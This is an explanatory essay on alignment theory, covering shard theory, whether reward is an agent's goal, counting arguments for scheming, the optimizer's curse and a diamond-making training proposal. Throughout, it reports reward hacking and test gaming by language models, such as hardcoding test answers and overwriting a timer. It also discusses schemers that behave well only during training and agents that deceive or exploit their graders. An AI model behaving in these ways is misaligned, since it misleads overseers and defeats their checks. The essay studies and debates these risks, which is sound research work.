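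Such a collection wouldn't help much with an unfamiliar kind of task, so very broad training does favour something more general. That could be "get whatever the grader gives out" or "do what the user asked", which lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader makes no mistakes. When a grader accepts a convincing wrong answer, the update favours pleasing the grader over doing the task. The limits of exploration therefore protect the intended value only to the extent that reward and task agree in the episodes the agent experiences, and they often disagree on hard tasks.

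Christiano made a claim similar to Chan's. He expected an agent to maximise reward "conditioned on the episode appearing in training", because that is what gradient descent would select for. The condition rules out some long-term schemes. If an agent gave up reward in one episode to influence which episodes its developers trained on, training would discourage this, because the update would be based only on the lower reward.

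Turner thought that even this went too far, because trained agents often fail to maximise reward on the episodes they trained on. Suppose that AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, could earn a million extra points from a glitch by performing 300 precise actions in a row. The policy with the highest reward would use the glitch. But even with a 50% chance of taking each correct action by accident, AlphaStar would complete the sequence only about once in 2 × 10^90 attempts. Gradient descent updates the policy based on what it actually did, and in practice the policy will never do this. Unlimited training might not help either, because the policy might settle into its existing strategies so quickly that its chance of finding the glitch shrank towards zero.

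The glitch is a good objection to predicting behaviour from the highest-reward policy that could exist. But it doesn't answer Chan's argument, which requires only that systems with a concept of reward do somewhat better on the episodes that occur in training.

Turner complains more broadly that people use selection to avoid thinking about mechanism. An owner interviewing dogsitters can turn away one who steals during the interview, but can't observe what the others will do alone in the house. The interview helps only if stealing in front of the owner predicts stealing in private. Likewise, gradient descent has no access to what a system will do outside training. It can favour a trait that appears outside training only if the trait is connected to behaviour in training, and someone who predicts the trait should be able to explain the connection.

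Byrnes also argued against Chan that developers don't want reward hacking and will change the training procedure if they see it. One reply was that this only adds a second layer of selection, because developers who stop training when some other measure looks good are selecting for the original reward plus that measure. Turner disagreed, because no gradients flow from the other measure into the network. A developer who trains 12 versions and keeps the best one supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection, which is very little compared with what millions of updates can supply.

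Chan preferred a summary by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who compared the idea that agents pursue reward to Newtonian mechanics and Turner's account to general relativity. Newton's theory is wrong in important cases but good enough in most others. The comparison seems fair for systems trained on a wide range of tasks, though a theory that works in most cases is a poor guide to rare and harmful ones.

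### Agents that plan

On 18 September 2023, Turner added a note to the essay restricting it to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which covers REINFORCE and its descendant PPO. A model-free method adjusts a policy using the rewards the agent has received. A model-based method also learns to predict the results of actions and uses those predictions to choose between them. Turner had originally expressed more confidence that the essay's main lessons would apply to both kinds of method.

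The restriction matters because planning gets around the limits of exploration. The pseudonymous writer gwern, one of the essay's most persistent critics, gives the example of cheese that has been moved. A mouse has to visit the old place a few times and find nothing before it learns of the change, while a person who is told the new location can go straight there. Similarly, an agent that plans well enough could work out that tampering would bring it reward without ever having tried it.

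Gwern also points to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for Go and chess, which searches through possible future moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good each position is. The estimates have errors, but gwern argues that enough search would correct for them, so that the whole system pursues its true reward. Go programs of this type gave up territory when they were ahead to make victory more certain, because their reward depended only on winning and not on the margin. Turner replied that AlphaZero searches over estimates that the network learned from past reward, not over reward itself. Turner would agree with gwern if most of the system's power came from searching on the reward signal directly.

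How far AlphaZero pursues reward therefore depends on how much its play relies on search. But we can't learn from AlphaZero whether a system would choose reward over its task, because in Go the task is to win and winning is what gets rewarded.

Gwern's better example stays within Turner's restriction. A machine has two levers. At first the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives nothing, so REINFORCE trains a simple network without memory to pull the left lever. When the rewards swap, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. The same algorithm can also train, over many swaps, a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching, without further training. The model-free algorithm has produced a system that keeps track of which lever gives the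 reward and pulls it.

So a developer can't conclude that a system won't pursue reward just because it was trained with a model-free method. The example is limited, though, because the network receives its rewards as inputs and the levers offer no task apart from getting reward. Language models don't usually receive their rewards as inputs, but they often receive information that closely predicts them, such as test results.

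The 2023 note also weakens Turner's evidence from people. The essay relies on human examples, such as the pizza and the avoidance of drugs, but people plan, especially when they make important decisions. If the argument covers only model-free learning, people are at best a partial example of it.

### What Turner took back

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner replied on 19 December 2025 with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

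Turner's answer was no, because people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is gaming the specification, as when a model writes a test's expected answers into its program instead of writing a program that works. The other is optimising for the reward signal, as when a model overwrites its reward function to always return the largest possible number. The 2022 essay concerned only the reward signal, and nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming. Turner had drafted a post admitting a partial mistake before remembering this. In a comment on another group's results, Turner (who posts as TurnTrout) likewise said that the AI optimises for things like passing the tests.

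But Turner did withdraw one of the 2022 arguments, which went roughly as follows. Reward could become a system's main goal only if training reinforced reward-seeking early, before other values took hold. But early in training the system doesn't know what reward is, and by the time it finds out, it already cares about other things. People fit this pattern, since they come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has reward circuitry.

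Turner's 2022 argument doesn't fit language models, because they learn concepts like "reward" and "reward optimization" in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner hadn't appreciated this at the time, although he did say in the essay that he hadn't analysed pretraining. Language models can therefore think about reward from the first episode, and by Turner's own account of learning, training can then reinforce those thoughts.

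This also undoes the essay's quick reply to the question of why an early agent wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it". Turner answered that one might as well ask why it wouldn't think about the blue walls of the room, but a language model's training text contains a lot about AIs that pursue reward and very little about AIs that pursue blue walls.

Turner now considers the pursuit of reward for its own sake more likely than in 2022, partly because a model that has learned the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI may behave that way. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce this behavior spontaneously.

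The claim that reward is not a system's goal by definition still stands. Turner has had to defend it against opponents including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, whose talk Turner understood as claiming that reinforcement learning trains reward maximisers. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay, agrees with Turner on the definition but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in practice. The method of predicting values from the path of training also still stands, but it no longer supports the reassuring prediction that reward comes too late to matter. Applying it to a pretrained model means looking at how often thoughts about reward come up and whether acting on them is rewarded.

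Some readers of the 2025 essay doubted that the distinction between reward and specification gaming matters much. One thought that in some coding contexts OpenAI's o3 "wants" to solve the task, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model wouldn't necessarily rewire its own reward, but a more capable version might be dangerous for similar reasons. Another reader asked how plans should change if a model wanted the literal signal, given that there may be no signal after training. Others answered that developers would have to work harder to secure the reward, and that future systems may keep learning after release.

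Some cases are borderline. One model, told to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One reader thought this looked like hacking the reward itself, while another argued that the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera would. Either way, the timer was wrong and the model got credit for the false time.

### Counting the goals that training could produce

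People have also tried to predict an AI's goals by counting the possible ones. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a version about scheming in his report *Scheming AIs*. In this version, an AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training without scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training will help it pursue that goal later. There are thus "more" schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce one.

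In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Pope attacked this reasoning with a parody. In it, a network is trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs with 19,999 possible sums. Among all the functions that get the 992 examples right, the share that add even half of the other pairs correctly is too small for standard software to compute. By the logic of counting, the network should overfit, memorising its examples and failing at everything else, but in practice networks learn to add.

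Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions that ordinary training avoids. By rewarding networks for failing on other examples, Goldstein's group produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and close to chance on everything else. These networks lay close to a good one that ordinary training had produced, which scored 98.5% on new examples. Training can therefore reliably miss harmful possibilities even when they are plentiful and close by.

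Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there's no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how people divide the possibilities. If the options are that something happens or doesn't, everything gets a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

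Evan Hubinger objected that they had counted the wrong things. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, and simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Someone who counts settings will therefore correctly predict that networks learn to add. But Hubinger accepted that nobody understands these settings well enough to do the count for scheming. One reader also wondered what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, its bias is very probably close to 60%, however many other biases it could have had.

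Byrnes's reply is harder to answer. A test on new examples will expose an overfitted network because it gets them wrong, but a capable schemer answers both the training and test examples correctly in order to pass. If an AI understands its situation and can plan, nearly any goal, including making everything black, would lead it to behave well in training. The success of networks at addition shows that training tends to find functions that work on new examples, but this tendency doesn't separate honest systems from scheming ones. Training's bias towards simplicity doesn't help much either, since the simplest possible goal would almost certainly not be one that people want.

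The reply applies only if the AI can already scheme. Byrnes accepted that small game-playing agents can't, and wasn't sure that scheming was a good way to think about the language models of the time. One game-playing agent had learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. After its trainers moved the coin in a few per cent of episodes, it learned to go for the coin. An agent that knew about the test and had other plans might also have gone for the coin without giving up those plans.

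Belrose and Pope therefore show that counting functions is not a good reason to expect scheming, but refuting that argument doesn't show that scheming is rare. Their figure of 0.1% needs evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular. They briefly offered some, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. Carlsmith replied that if such evidence holds up, it matters much more than whether counting is a good way to reason without it.

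## Whether learned values must hold up in every situation

Even if training seldom produces schemers, the values it does produce will have gaps, odd triggers and associations left over from accidents early in training. A common objection to shard theory is that a very capable agent would find such flaws in its own values and exploit them, so the values would have to be right in every situation it could think of. Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, replies that an agent's values direct its search for plans, and no part of the agent has to be searching for plans that fool those values.

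### A value made of thousands of rules

Turner gives the example of a person who values candy. In his account, the value consists of a few thousand small rules that tens of thousands of rewarding experiences have built up over a lifetime. One rule is to grab candy in the centre of view. Another makes getting candy a goal when the person is hungry, has low blood sugar and is considering a plan that could lead to candy. A third makes the person salivate on hearing the word "candy" if their hunger is above 20 on some scale.

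A person can still value candy after a lot of change to the individual rules, but not after much change to the concept those rules share. Someone who lost the third rule would still value candy, as would someone whose rule responded to "sweets" instead, or whose other rules had become somewhat stronger or weaker. But if the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry.

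Turner also thinks it is a confusion to talk about maximising a shard, because a shard doesn't assign a number to every possible future. (One could look for whatever makes the shard's circuits fire hardest, but that would probably be some strange stimulus with no candy in it.)

This argument is persuasive about missing rules, but other designs can also work with some rules missing. Byrnes pointed out that a grader made of a billion stored patterns, each with its own grade, would work about as well without a few of them. Charles Foster, who commented on Turner's draft, noted that dependence on context also has a drawback, because a value that training instils in one context may not activate in another where developers want it.

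### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner imagines a mother who can choose what her son cares about after he has been goofing off at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this boy value-child. Or she could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this boy evaluation-child.

At first the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child learns more about how his mother thinks. Her crush on the gym teacher makes her overrate plans that keep her son near him, so the boy spends more time around the teacher and less on his work. Once he is far more intelligent than she is, he discovers that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million, whereas a good day at school used to get an 8 or a 9.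 He is still pursuing exactly what she made him care about, and he hasn't tampered with anything.

Value-child arrives at school to find his friends talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in maths and learn less, so he asks another boy about problem 3 and walks away. He compares plans too, but only to get his work done.

Turner calls an agent like evaluation-child a grader-optimizer. He had to clarify the term because readers applied it to any agent that rates its options. A person is a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life is to find the plan he would rate as the most fun, but not if he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun. The term describes what an agent wants, not how it learned to want it, so developers can grade an agent throughout training without producing a grader-optimizer.

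Turner concludes that developers should give up on designs in which an AI ultimately aims for its overseers' approval. He makes an exception for AIs with only a few possible actions, because probably none of those actions would fool the overseers. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart AI to find one that would fool them.

### Every plan or every training situation

Evaluation-child is safe only if the grading is robust. Turner's plan also requires the developers to judge correctly, but their judgments have to cover different things.

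Let G be the grade that a plan receives. For an agent that looks through every plan it can imagine and picks the one with the highest grade, the developers need

max G(b), over all bad plans b < max G(g), over all good plans g

The grader can misjudge any number of plans, as long as it never rates a bad plan as highly as the best good one. But one such error is enough to ruin the result, and it could occur in any of a huge number of plans. With ten options at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 plans.

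For an agent that learns its values from reward, the condition is roughly that

for every situation s that training visits, the reward in s strengthens the intended behaviour

A training run of a billion episodes with 50 steps each visits at most 50 billion situations. The developers may even make mistakes in some of them, since a few bad updates among many good ones needn't change what the agent comes to value.

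The second condition is much easier to meet, but it guarantees much less. It doesn't cover what the agent does in situations outside training, where Turner relies on the agent having learned a value that carries over.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner offers some evidence that robust grading is the wrong requirement. Nobody knows how to write a safe objective for a superintelligent planner, even when the task is to make diamonds, or to duplicate one strawberry and then stop. If the difficulty came from the complexity of human values, the strawberry task should be easy, so Turner infers that the difficulty comes from robust grading itself. But it may instead be hard to give a superintelligence any precise goal, by any method. Turner's method hasn't produced a superintelligence that can safely duplicate a strawberry either, so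 the failures are consistent with both explanations.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, objected that even the second condition demands a fairly robust reward. He was worried about new situations that follow naturally from the ones already in the data, not about inputs that nothing in the world would ever produce, such as a sequence of flashing lights that makes people enjoy kicking puppies. A learning agent keeps running into these new situations, and it may anticipate them before its trainers do. For example, it might hide a diamond from the evaluation system and then receive no reward for being near it.

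Turner asked why such mistakes would matter so much. Steiner answered that there may be many natural concepts close to "diamond". If the trainers accidentally show the agent some cubic zirconia, or the software freezes for a few minutes, each error could shift the agent's value slightly towards a neighbouring concept, and no single shift would be large enough for the agent to resist. Turner replied that, even so, being careful about the rewards the agent actually receives is very different from guaranteeing the right grade in every situation it could imagine.

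That seems right, but being careful requires many decisions that the theory doesn't yet settle. *shard theory alignment requires magic* uses "magic" to mean a step that nobody yet knows how to do, and says people overlook how much the plan leaves open. Under the plan, developers start with a model of sensory data and train an agent on top of it, but they still have to work out which curriculum and reward signal to use.

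### Avoiding one's own bad situations

Imperfect values might still cause a disaster in the rare situations where they go badly wrong. Turner answers that an agent can stay out of such situations. He describes a man who is kind except when he is with his wife at one particular holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows what happens at the house and isn't already there, his kinder values will lead him to stay away and try to fix the problem.

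Suppose that one situation in a million brings out harmful behaviour in an AI, and that the AI makes 100 million decisions. If it meets situations at random, the expected number of failures is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

and the chance of no failures at all is e^−100, which is effectively zero. If the AI is a thousand times better than chance at avoiding these situations, the expected number falls to 0.1, and the chance of no failures is e^−0.1, or about 90%. An AI that seeks such situations out, as evaluation-child does, will almost surely fail, because it needs to find only one.

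Avoidance can greatly reduce the risk, though this AI still has a 10% chance of at least one failure. To have a 99% probability of no failures, it would need to be 10,000 times better than chance at avoidance.

The calculation also treats the thousandfold improvement as applying equally to every harmful situation. Suppose instead that the AI recognises 99% of them and avoids those perfectly, but meets the other 1% at the old rate because it doesn't know they are dangerous. The expected number of failures is then 1, and the chance of none is about 37%. Even with perfect avoidance of the situations it recognised, the AI would have to recognise 99.9% of them all to reach the thousandfold figure.

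Avoidance works only if the agent knows in advance that a certain kind of situation will bring out behaviour it now disapproves of. Its better values must guide its decision to stay away, which is why Turner stipulates that the man doesn't start in the house. The agent must also be able to stay away, but people may deliberately lead an AI into the situation it would avoid. Turner accepts that value-child would probably make bad decisions if somebody who wanted him to stop working controlled everything he saw.

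Knowing which situations are dangerous is probably the hardest part. The man presumably found out about the house by becoming abusive there. An AI that learns the same way can avoid a second failure, but to avoid the first, it would have to predict its own behaviour in situations it has never met, or its developers would have to find the dangerous ones in testing.

### The optimizer's curse

Even in ordinary situations, an agent that compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

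Suppose that each option has a true value and an error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent sees only their sum, which it uses as its estimate. If it picks the option with the highest estimate out of 1,000, that estimate averages about 4.6. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of this on average, so the true value averages about 2.3. This is well below the estimate but still far better than a random pick, which would average 0.

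An agent that knows about the curse can halve all its estimates to remove the disappointment, but it will still pick the same option because the ranking doesn't change. One person who discussed this with Turner concluded that the curse is typically something to accept. Turner answered that "a small error is not the same as a maximal error."

How bad the error gets depends on its distribution, particularly on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has heavy tails if extremes are much more common than in a normal distribution, or bell curve. The table below shows the average true value of the chosen option with normally distributed error and with error from the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example.

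| Options compared | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.000006 |

Considering more options keeps helping if the errors are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, it helps a little at first and then the gain disappears. For example, the largest of 1,000 Cauchy errors is typically in the hundreds, so a true value of 2 or 3 has almost no effect on which option is chosen.

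Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved something similar about language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. When developers train a model on human feedback, they usually have a second model predict people's ratings, and they penalise the model being trained for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the errors in the predicted ratings have light tails and are independent of true value, the best policy keeps improving as the developers relax the penalty. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

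A policy could do this without much penalty. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that mistakenly scores a million points. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand would get an average of 1,000 points from them. Its other outputs would be the same as before, and the KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between the two policies, would be only about 0.006.

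Training would not necessarily find this policy. A run that samples 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of producing one of the mistaken million-point outputs, and Turner's argument about exploration applies to the rest. Kwa and colleagues also tested several open reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed. But an AI that wants a high score and understands the scoring model can deliberately look for such mistaken outputs, as evaluation-child does.

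Jacek Karwowski and colleagues studied milder errors in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They optimised policies for imperfect rewards in many small simulated environments, and found that performance on the true reward often rose at first and then fell. They explain this by treating each policy as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function is a direction through it. If the directions of the true and imperfect rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in either direction raises both rewards. But once the policy reaches a side, it has to move along that side to keep raising the imperfect reward, which may lower the true one.

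If developers know how far apart the two directions could be, they can stop optimizing before the true reward might fall, though this often means stopping too early. This supports Turner's view that the problem comes in degrees and that an imperfect target can be useful under moderate optimization pressure.

### Which plans the agent considers

Turner expects value-child to still suffer from the optimizer's curse, but only mildly, because the child doesn't consider the plans he would overrate most.

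Turner gives the example of an AI that values diamonds and could imagine, in detail, a superintelligence that would trick it into approving a worthless plan. If the AI did imagine this, its diamond shard might give the plan the highest score the computer can store. But the AI first has to decide whether to think about the superintelligence. It can predict that doing so would leave it deluded and with fewer diamonds, so it rates the thought at −1 and works on its manufacturing methods instead. Evaluation-child would want to think about the superintelligence because he cares only about the score.

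One commenter compared an agent's choice of plans to choosing pictures. If a program searched every possible image for the one that a face-recognition network scored highest, it would probably find a meaningless pattern. But if it drew 10,000 images from a network trained to generate realistic photographs of faces and kept the five with the highest scores, the commenter would bet that all five would be faces. The agent's habits of thought, which training has shaped to produce plans that work, would play the same part as the network that generates the images.

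But a capable agent also thinks of new things. Another participant in that discussion imagined an AI whose value for money also covers counterfeit money, because its training included none. An AI that can think of opening a printing shop should also be able to think of printing banknotes. The first commenter replied that the AI has learned the steps that lead to real money and would have no particular reason to prefer steps that lead to counterfeit money. That reply seems too confident when counterfeiting is much easier and the AI's values don't count against it.

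In an imaginary dialogue with the alignment researcher Nate Soares, Turner anticipates a version of this worry, that if getting smarter means considering more options, the curse will come back as the AI improves. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to get smarter in a way that makes it delude itself, and will avoid doing so for the same reasons people would want it to. This applies the avoidance argument to thoughts instead of places, and it requires the AI to foresee the effect.

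Turner conceded that value-child can still make terrible mistakes. The commenter tailcalled suggested that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him work harder, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that the boy wouldn't be looking for such mistakes.

One part of an agent may also mislead another. Turner imagines a luxury shard that wins the altruism shard's support for buying a golden laptop by emphasising that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. He thinks this is roughly what people call motivated reasoning, and expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its values to reach an agreement. Until then, part of the agent may search for ways to fool its better values.

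### Whose idea of a diamond?

Byrnes thought the comparison between the two children was unfair. If he wants an AI to make diamonds, an AI that aims for a grader's approval can go wrong because the grader's idea of a diamond differs from his, and an AI that values diamonds directly can go wrong because its own idea differs from his. In the second case, the AI would think it had found a brilliant new way to make diamonds, while Byrnes would think it had exploited a loophole. This conflict is "just off-stage," as Byrnes put it, and seems to have gone away only because the programmer is no longer in the picture.

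The two talked further, and Turner blamed the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing. When someone else raised a similar point, he answered that a child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. But he acknowledged that if an AI values paperclips and people value love, its plans will systematically be bad for people. He wouldn't call this the optimizer's curse, since the AI hasn't overestimated anything by its own standards.

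Shah made a more general objection: any useful AI will select its plans very strongly for something, and every proposal carries the risk that what the AI selects for is slightly different from what people want. Evaluation-child might trick the evaluator, and value-child's mother might instil the wrong value. She might get an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Shah thought Turner had examined the first risk closely but had assumed that value-child's mother would succeed.

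Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, just as there isn't exactly one correct way to love one's mother. But Shah was worried about wrong rules rather than missing ones, and hadn't claimed that values must be perfect. A trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for making it. Or the AI might earn its rewards by thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". That thought leads to diamonds in training, but the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. These cases are like replacing the candy with flowers, so the candy example doesn't help with them.

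Shah also thought Turner held graders to too high a standard, because a grader can contain errors as long as the agent can't exploit them. Turner doubted that anyone would train a grader that secure, and was about 90% confident that no one would, even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the agent.

Their longest exchange was about a short program Turner had written to show how value-child might plan. It proposes five changes to a plan, predicts the results, and keeps the first change that its diamond shard rates as an improvement. Shah said that this looked like an ordinary optimizer with a grader. Turner answered that the two differ in where their proposals come from. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as scoring plans differently, because they have spent their lives caring about different things. Similarly, an AI rewarded in training for making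 diamonds will propose ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for getting high scores will propose studying the scoring program. Turner admitted that he still had no satisfactory definition that separated the two kinds of agent.

Shah responded that the argument then rests on the history of training, which Turner's comparison had mostly left out. This seems correct. If value-child is safe because of how he learned to think of plans, then calling him safe is a prediction about what a particular kind of training will produce, and a description of how the finished mind works doesn't establish that prediction. Shah also pointed out that developers who want to instil values directly still need a way to notice when an AI has learned slightly different values. For this he would use much the same oversight methods as before, such as having AI systems help people check each other's work. Turner's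 argument rules out these methods only if the aim is to make the AI care most about the overseer's verdict.

### When the agent values a means for its own sake

Treating means as ends is a wrong value that is especially easy to instil, because people who give feedback tend to reward both a good result and the steps they think will lead to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which the two are mixed even slightly, and the behaviour that earns the most mixed reward does very badly on the true reward, which counts only the result.

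A made-up delivery robot shows how this can happen. The robot gets 1 point for delivering a parcel, which ends the task. Its trainers add 0.01 points for every minute that it holds the parcel, since it can't deliver a parcel it doesn't have. Suppose the robot counts each minute as worth 0.1% less than the one before. Holding the parcel forever is then worth

0.01 + 0.01 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.999² + … = 10

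so a robot that maximises this total never delivers anything. Any bonus above 0.001 points a minute has the same effect.

A robot made of shards might do better. If it had a strong habit of delivering parcels and a weak liking for holding them, it would probably deliver them a little late. Similarly, many people like money for its own sake, but most of them still spend it. In the original robot, a small error causes total failure because the robot adds up the tiny bonus over an unlimited future and acts on the total.

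But training could also teach a robot made of shards to hold on to its parcels. If it sometimes dawdled and earned more reward for it, the updates would strengthen dawdling. Turner's argument depends on the rewards the robot actually receives being right, and in this case they would be wrong. The weak liking might not stay weak, either. One critic of *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* expects a mature agent to work out what its shards are for, turn them into explicit goals, and start maximising those goals.

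## The diamond-making proposal and the problem of reflection

Turner had already written a story in which an AI turns its shards into explicit goals and the plan still works. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that cares about diamonds while it is still stupid and keeps caring about them as it grows far more intelligent than people. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much simpler, so nobody has to settle what sort of future people want. The exercise counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it then makes lots of diamonds.

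Turner made up most of the details, and he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language models than from the robot in his story. But he expected the general approach to work for some foreseeable choice of details.

### From a pretrained network to a diamond maker

| Stage | Training | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The network learns to predict large amounts of data, with more about diamonds than usual | A concept of diamond close to the human one |
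| Imitation | It copies people moving around in simulations, some of them heading for diamonds, and then controls a real robot | Competent movement, with decisions that already use the concept |
| Reward for reaching diamonds | Policy-gradient training rewards the robot for approaching diamonds and penalises it for approaching other things | A diamond shard stronger than any shard for gems or shiny things |
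| Harder tasks | The robot wins simulated chess games and solves mazes, with a diamond at the end of each | Planning ability that serves the diamond shard |
| Reflection | The AI comes to understand its own values and how training changes them | A decision to keep caring about diamonds |

Rewarding the robot for approaching diamonds might teach it to approach gems, or shiny things, or objects in general. To prevent this, the trainers also show it scenes without diamonds and penalise it for approaching what it finds there. A scene with a sapphire discourages the rule "go to gems", one with five chairs discourages "go to objects", and one with a white shiny object discourages "go to shiny things". Turner expects updates to build on concepts the network already has, and "if there is a diamond, approach it" is a simple rule that produces the correct behaviour in every scene. A few mistaken rewards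 shouldn't matter much, though they might leave the robot with a slight habit of turning round near walls.

The trainers never have to define a diamond or say how pure it must be. The robot heads for whatever best fits its own concept of a diamond, which pretraining has made similar to the human one.

Turner assumes that the robot doesn't yet know about its training, so it can't be approaching diamonds just to stop the trainers from changing its values. He also expects it to value reward only weakly, because it will learn about reward after it comes to value diamonds. Both premises look less likely to hold now than they did in 2022. Turner has since withdrawn the timing argument for language models, and a robot built on a large pretrained network might likewise know about reward and training from the start.

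To stop the AI from settling for a few diamonds, the trainers offer it gambles. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which averages 2.5. Turner accepts that this could also make the AI care more about reward.

The chess games and mazes then make the AI smarter. In Turner's account, training strengthens the diamond shard most because a diamond is present whenever the AI gets reward. Training also preserves the AI's concept of a diamond, since decisions based on it already earn reward and replacing it with an alien substitute would gain little. Other shards form along the way, including one for winning games, a weak one for human approval, and one for seeking power, which helps with many tasks. By the time the AI could steal diamonds from its developers, it is smart enough to wait.

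The AI begins to reflect, or reason about its own values and thinking, because it has to predict what it will do. Turner gives the example of a person who wants pretzels only when pretzels are nearby. If he forgets this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he'll walk past the bag and leave the house without eating. An AI that predicts its own future observations likewise has to learn which situations activate which of its shards, and eventually how training changes those shards.

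The AI now has an alignment problem of its own. More training would make it smarter but might strengthen its power-seeking shard at the expense of diamonds. It has some advantages over human developers, since it can inspect its own weights, test each update on a copy, restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift, and set its learning rate to zero.

The AI's shards still sometimes conflict. For example, a nearby diamond might activate a shard for looking at diamonds, so the AI goes to look and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 diamonds elsewhere. It could have acquired the 100 first and looked afterwards, so a consistent policy would serve both shards better. Turner calls the resulting agreement a "values handshake". The AI combines its shards into a utility function, which scores outcomes the same way in every situation. Since the shard for acquiring more diamonds has been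 dominant for most of training, the AI makes a great many diamonds.

### The problem that MIRI set

The original diamond problem, which is still unsolved, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI alignment. In *Diamond maximizer*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a formula for an agent that would create about as much diamond as physically possible, given an impossibly large computer. Diamond is defined as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the agent's score is the total time that atoms spend in this state. The precise goal removes the complexity of human values, and the huge computer removes the question of how to make the agent clever enough.

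Nobody knows in advance what terms the agent will use to model the world, so the formula must identify carbon even if the agent's physics doesn't mention atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, treats this as a hard problem even for an agent that has unlimited computing power and never meets another agent like itself. Turner's plan needs no formula, but he lists a related open question. What does it mean for an AI to be near a diamond if it first believes it is a robot and then discovers that it runs on servers in many places?

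MIRI also differs from Turner in wanting a system that definitely optimises one simple quantity. In a note added to his essay in December 2022, Turner said that he was not trying to build such a system, which he considered extremely hard and contrary to how minds naturally develop. An AI that spent a tenth of a galaxy on diamonds and the rest on games and power would pass Turner's test but not MIRI's.

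Nate Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, made the same distinction on MIRI's behalf. The original problem was meant to show how to point a mind at a target in general, and Soares thought that Turner's method would not show this even if it worked a little. Turner replied by comparing his method to the advice "use deep learning", which is good advice for someone who wants a computer to recognise images, although it doesn't tell them how to write the image features by hand. He also thinks the assumption of unlimited computing power leads researchers towards agents that search through every possible plan, a design he considers basically impossible to align.

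So part of their dispute is about what should count as progress. But Soares also predicted that Turner's plan would fail by Turner's own standard, because the AI would fill the universe with something other than diamond.

### Unrelated values and near-substitutes

Soares doubts that a robot whose training focuses entirely on diamonds would ever learn to think. When the trainers add tasks that require thought, the rewards will also strengthen whatever helps with thinking, such as a drive to understand the world or to use memory efficiently. The more intelligence the trainers demand, the more of these unrelated values the AI acquires.

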